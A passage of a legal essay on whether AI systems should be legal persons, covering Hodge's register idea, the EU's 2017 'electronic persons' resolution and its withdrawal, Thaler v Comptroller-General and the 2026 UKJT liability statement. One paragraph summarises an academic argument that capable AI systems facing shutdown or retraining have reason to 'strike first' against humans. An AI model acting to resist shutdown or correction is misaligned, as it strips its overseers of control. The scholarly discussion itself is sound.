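Wagner also makes an exception that fits Hodge's banks rather well. The argument assumes that manufacturers sell robots as sealed bundles of hardware and software. If users can assemble a robot from separate parts, or alter its safety features, a victim may be unable to work out which part caused the accident. A robot with its own personality and insurance would then be a "one-stop-shop", because the victim could claim from the robot's insurer, which would have to pursue whoever was responsible. A bank's trading system may well combine one firm's model with another firm's data and the bank's own instructions, so the pension fund could face this difficulty. But the 2018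 Act gives injured people a one-stop shop without making the car a legal person. It makes the insurer liable and leaves it to pursue the others.

Economists have proposed an alternative that doesn't require a new legal person. Guerra and colleagues (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, call it "manufacturer residual liability". Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers bear the cost of accidents that nobody's negligence caused. If neither the bank nor the fund was negligent, the developer would owe the £40 million. This gives the developer a reason to build a safer system, and it fills the liability gap that worried Hodge when he asked whether it was fair to hold humans liable for algorithms that machines write. A small developer might not be able to pay £40 million, however, so the rule may still depend on insurance.

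Recent critics have mostly restated the worry about the shield. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) warns of moral hazard: developers who can blame a legally recognised machine will take less care over design and testing. Baeyaert also insists that liability and personality are separate questions, since the law can make a firm strictly liable, or liable as an employer is for its staff, without recognising the machine at all. But Baeyaert concedes that these doctrines often presuppose a clear chain of causation and an identifiable defendant, which may not exist when many firms contribute to a system. Baeyaert ends up favouring limited recognition in some settings, with humans keeping ultimate liability, which is close to Hodge's machine with a responsible owner.

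*Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, is more hostile. It argues that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability, and that technology investors now want to do the same with robot personhood. As an argument against every form of legal personality, this goes too far, because it would also condemn the company that owns the bakery's van. It is more persuasive about politics, because banks would have an obvious interest in lobbying for a register without the clause that makes them pay.

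### Incentives for the machine itself

These arguments all concern the incentives of humans and their firms, whereas Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, look at those of the AI system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers highly capable future systems whose goals conflict with ours. If humans can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, it has little to gain from cooperating and good reason to strike first, and humans who realise this have reason to strike first too. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm would let the two sides trade, and that a system expecting to profit from years of trade would have something to lose by starting a fight.

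The argument depends on systems that pursue goals over long periods and care about what they own, which Hodge's plan does not require. It also fits badly with his machine, which would own its copyrights but have no stake of its own to protect, because the bank would own the machine and could take whatever it earned. Parliament could give the machine a stake only by letting it keep property that its owner could not touch. The bank could then fairly object to paying £38.8 million for the mistakes of a machine whose earnings it could no longer take.

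## The European Parliament's "electronic persons" and the law since

On 16 February 2017, two years before Lord Hodge's Edinburgh lecture, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots that mentioned making some of them "electronic persons". Members backed it by more than three votes to one, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary. The resolution was not a law. It asked the European Commission to propose a directive, because the Parliament cannot draft EU legislation itself.

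In paragraph 59, the European Parliament (2017) listed six options for the Commission to study. The first was to require producers or owners of certain kinds of robot to buy insurance, much as car owners do. The next four concerned a compensation fund. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund, or who jointly bought insurance, might get limited liability. The Commission would have to decide whether all smart robots should share one fund, and whether contributors should pay once or throughout a robot's life. Each robot would have a registration number, so anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors' names and the most the fund would pay for damaged property.

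Only the sixth option involved personality. The Commission might, "in the long run", create a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It might also apply that status where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with third parties.

The Parliament was about as cautious as Hodge. It asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the options, and it said elsewhere in the resolution that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Under the Parliament's proposals, a manufacturer could have limited its liability by paying into the fund, while its robot remained ordinary property with no legal personality.

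The two schemes compare as follows:

| | European Parliament, 2017 | Hodge, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Smart robots, with personality for at least the most sophisticated | Computers in financial services |
| What registration does | Traces the robot and links it to its fund | Makes the machine a legal person |
| Who buys insurance | The producer or owner | The machine or its owner |
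| Compensation fund | Yes, to back up the insurance | No |
| Who owns the machine | Not settled for electronic persons | A financial institution |
| What the machine may own | Not stated | The intellectual property it creates |

A bank's trading program would fit badly into the Parliament's scheme because it runs on a server and has no real body. The proposed definition of a smart robot takes into account "the form of the robot's physical support", and the resolution has sections on driverless cars, drones, care robots and surgical robots.

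For victims, the biggest difference is the fund. Hodge rejected a levy-funded scheme as a replacement for insurance, but the Parliament wanted its fund to pay only when there was no insurance, which is a much narrower role. The fund would also settle who pays when a machine lacks the cover it should have, a question Hodge left open in April 2019. Britain already has a similar scheme for cars, in which the Motor Insurers' Bureau, financed by motor insurers, compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. A fund for trading systems would need to be far larger, since a single uninsured system could cost it £40 million.

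Hodge did not mention the resolution in his March 2019 lecture, or in the passages on legal personality in his three later ones. At De Montfort in 2023, he turned to EU law a few paragraphs after suggesting legal personality, but he discussed the Commission's draft liability directive instead. His scheme and the Parliament's are both modelled on compulsory motor insurance. Anyone who starts from that model is likely to arrive at something like a register of insured machines, so the similarities between the schemes are not good evidence that he borrowed from the Parliament.

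### The EU drops the idea

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter to the European Commission. According to the Law Commission's summary, they called legal personality for robots ethically and legally inappropriate. They argued that a robot with the same legal personality as a human would acquire human rights, such as the right to be paid. If its personality were modelled on a company's, it would need humans to represent and direct it, and they said a robot has none. Under a trust model, a human trustee would still have to manage the robot.

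The company argument is the one that matters for Hodge, because he compared his machine to a corporation in every lecture after the first. The argument works against a robot that nobody owns or directs, but it is much weaker against his machine, because a bank would own the machine and could appoint people to act for it.

In November 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability said it thought legal personality unnecessary. It reasoned that existing people and companies are generally answerable for the risks behind the harm, even when the technology is fully autonomous. Where they are not, it said, new laws aimed at them would work better than a new kind of person. It added that an electronic person would need money of its own before anyone could usefully sue it. A fixed sum would in effect cap victims' claims, and victims would then try to get around the cap by suing the people behind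 the machine, which is the same problem as the pension fund's missing £38.8 million.

In a resolution of 20 October 2020, the Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons and said that any reform of liability law should start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. It kept the part of the 2017 scheme that compensated victims, proposing that operators of high-risk systems should be strictly liable and should have to carry insurance.

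The Commission chose a weaker measure, an AI liability directive, which it proposed in September 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier for them to connect that fault with what the AI system did. Hodge described this proposal at De Montfort. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

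The EU passed a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the product may change as it continues to learn. The court can presume a defect or its effects if the technology's complexity makes them excessively difficult for a victim to prove. As adopted, the directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

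The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The EU therefore compensates many victims of AI without making AI a legal person. The directive would not help the pension fund Hodge had in mind in Edinburgh, however, because the fund's loss is purely financial.

Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do the same.

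### The machine that could not be an inventor

While the EU was abandoning the idea, Hodge had to decide a case about a machine's legal status. In late 2018 Stephen Thaler applied for two British patents and stated that he was not the inventor. He said a machine called DABUS had made both inventions on its own, and that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. The Comptroller-General, the official responsible for granting patents, turned him down. So did the High Court and, by a majority, the Court of Appeal.

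Hodge was one of the five UK Supreme Court judges who heard Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2023. They dismissed it unanimously on 20 December, in a judgment by Lord Kitchin. According to the court's press summary, *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023), the Patents Act 1977 requires an inventor to be a natural person. DABUS was not a person of any kind, so it could not be the inventor.

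Thaler also argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. He relied on accession, a rule under which the owner of a thing may also own what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The court disagreed because an invention is not a physical thing, and because the Act contains a complete code for deciding who may have a patent. Under that code, anyone other than the inventor must trace their right back to the inventor, and here there was no inventor in law.

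Hodge gave his De Montfort lecture between the hearing and the judgment. He told the audience that the court would rule "in the next few months", and it ruled 20 days later. He had heard the arguments almost nine months earlier and probably had a good idea of the outcome, but he still repeated his suggestion that the law could give an AI system legal personality.

The decision in *Thaler* is consistent with Hodge's lecture. The judges had to work out what Parliament meant in 1977, and the press summary stresses that they were not deciding whether inventions made by autonomous machines ought to be patentable. In the lecture, Hodge was discussing what the law might become. A judge can think a statute needs changing and still have to apply it as it stands. If the court had stretched "inventor" to include DABUS, it would have made the kind of change that Hodge had said since 2019 was a job for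 Parliament.

However, the case exposes a gap in his Edinburgh sketch. He said a registered machine could own the intellectual property it created. But only a natural person can be an inventor under the 1977 Act. A company cannot be one, even though it is a legal person, and neither could a registered machine. If the machine came up with a new drug by itself, there would still be no inventor, and neither the machine nor the bank that owned it could get a patent. Parliament would have to amend the Patents Act as well as create the register.

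Copyright might be easier, because the law does not obviously require that the person who makes the arrangements for a computer-generated work be human. A registered machine that arranged for another program to write a contract might therefore qualify.

*Thaler* is also weak evidence about what machines can do. The Comptroller had to accept Thaler's account of DABUS, so no court tested whether the machine had invented anything unaided. Thaler might have done better if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. A firm that wants a patent has a strong reason to describe its AI that way, which may keep the question of machine inventors out of court for some time.

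### The Law Commission's "radical" option

In July 2025, the Law Commission for England and Wales directly addressed legal personality at the end of its discussion paper on AI. It called legal personality a "potentially radical option" and made no recommendation. It noted that Saudi Arabia had granted "citizenship" to a robot named Sophia in 2017 and that a district of Tokyo had given an AI system "residency", but added that some commentators regarded both as publicity.

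The paper gives three reasons for granting AI systems legal personality. It could fill gaps in liability. It could encourage innovation, because developers would not be liable for their systems' debts. It might also encourage AI systems to behave safely, if they could be held liable themselves and had a reason to avoid liability. On the other hand, developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and it would be complicated to let a system hold enough money to make suing it worthwhile.

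The second reason in favour and the first reason against describe the same liability shield, first from the developer's side and then from the victim's. Company law has accepted such a shield for over a century, but with conditions. A British company must register, name its directors and the people who control it, and file annual accounts. The Law Commission thought something similar would probably be necessary for AI systems.

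These conditions would improve Hodge's register considerably. If a bank withdrew its trading system's profits every evening, the published accounts would show that the machine had nothing left, and lenders and others could see this before they dealt with it. The accounts would be less useful to a stranger whom the machine harms, such as the pension fund, which never chose to deal with it.

The Law Commission also doubted whether any existing system was advanced enough to deserve legal personality. It mentioned autonomy, awareness and intentionality as possible tests, and thought a spam filter should not qualify. Hodge set no such test. If the purpose is to create an insured defendant that can own property, a simple program that causes expensive damage may be a better candidate than a harmless but more advanced one.

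Legal personality also would not settle what the machine owed to others. If a registered machine had to take reasonable care, a court would need to know what counts as reasonable care from a machine that is better than a human professional at some parts of the job and worse at others. The Law Commission left this open, along with how to punish a machine that committed a crime.

### Existing law, according to the Taskforce

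A year later, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, reached a conclusion that seems to leave little need for Hodge's suggestion. The Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce published its statement on AI on 7 July 2026. Turner, whose book *Robot Rules* Hodge had cited in Edinburgh, wrote the statement with five others.

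The statement is not law, but judges may well follow it, as they followed the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency. At De Montfort, Hodge called the Taskforce's 2019 statement on smart contracts and crypto-assets "authoritative".

The Taskforce starts from the fact that AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot be liable. Responsibility therefore has to fall on the people and companies that develop, supply and use them. According to the law firm Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concludes that English law can generally assign this responsibility without a special regime for AI. Contracts will settle most disputes between businesses in a supply chain. Negligence will cover most accidents between strangers, and a developer or user is "highly likely" to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless that kind of act was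 unforeseeable.

Hodge had asked whether it was fair to hold humans liable when AI systems write their own algorithms. The Taskforce answers that English courts probably will hold them liable, provided they could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed. A bank could not avoid liability simply by proving that nobody told its system to place a particular order.

English law offers less protection to someone harmed when no human was at fault. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that strict product liability in England usually covers AI in a physical product, such as a robot lawnmower, but not standalone software. An employer can be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, but nobody can be liable for an AI system in the same way, because the system itself cannot commit a wrong. When nobody is liable, "the risk of harm lies where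 it falls", in the Taskforce's words, which means the person harmed bears the loss.

The pension fund bears the whole £40 million loss if the bank tested its trading system properly and could not have foreseen the flood of orders. Even if the bank was careless, the fund may lose its claim, because English negligence law is reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Existing law is sufficient in the sense that a judge could use it to decide the case, but the fund might not get its money back.

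Fraud also remains difficult. The statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. It covers false statements by chatbots, but a claim in deceit requires a developer or user who intended the false statement, or was reckless about its truth, and who meant someone to believe it. Customers misled by a bank's sales program would therefore have no claim in deceit if nobody at the bank knew or suspected that its statements were false, but they might have a claim in negligence if the bank had presented the program as speaking on its behalf.

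Hodge's view that judges could not build the necessary law case by case is therefore more defensible than the Taskforce's headline conclusion suggests. The two were also addressing somewhat different subjects. In March 2019, Hodge was discussing "a suitable legal regime for Fintech", which included contracts between machines, digital property and financial regulation as well as harm. The Taskforce was describing how courts would deal with harm from AI in any industry, and its conclusion does not mean that courts could create a register or a duty to insure.

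Lord Hodge was too pessimistic about property, though. In 2019 he expected the law to need new rules for digital assets, but English courts have since recognised crypto-assets as property, with the Taskforce's help. Legislation followed, but judges had already developed much of the law.

Lawyers disagree about how well existing law works in practice. In March 2026, while the Taskforce was finishing its statement, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomed the project but said that it needed to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay (quoted in CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm*, 2026). The Taskforce accepts that an opaque system may make it hard to show what would have happened without the defendant's mistake. A victim may have a good legal claim but be unable to afford the experts needed to prove it.

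The next change in English law may come from the Law Commission's review of product liability, which is considering how the rules should apply to AI and other software. If Parliament extended strict liability to standalone programs, many victims would no longer have to prove that anyone was careless, without the programs becoming legal persons. The pension fund would benefit only if Parliament also extended the rules to financial losses.
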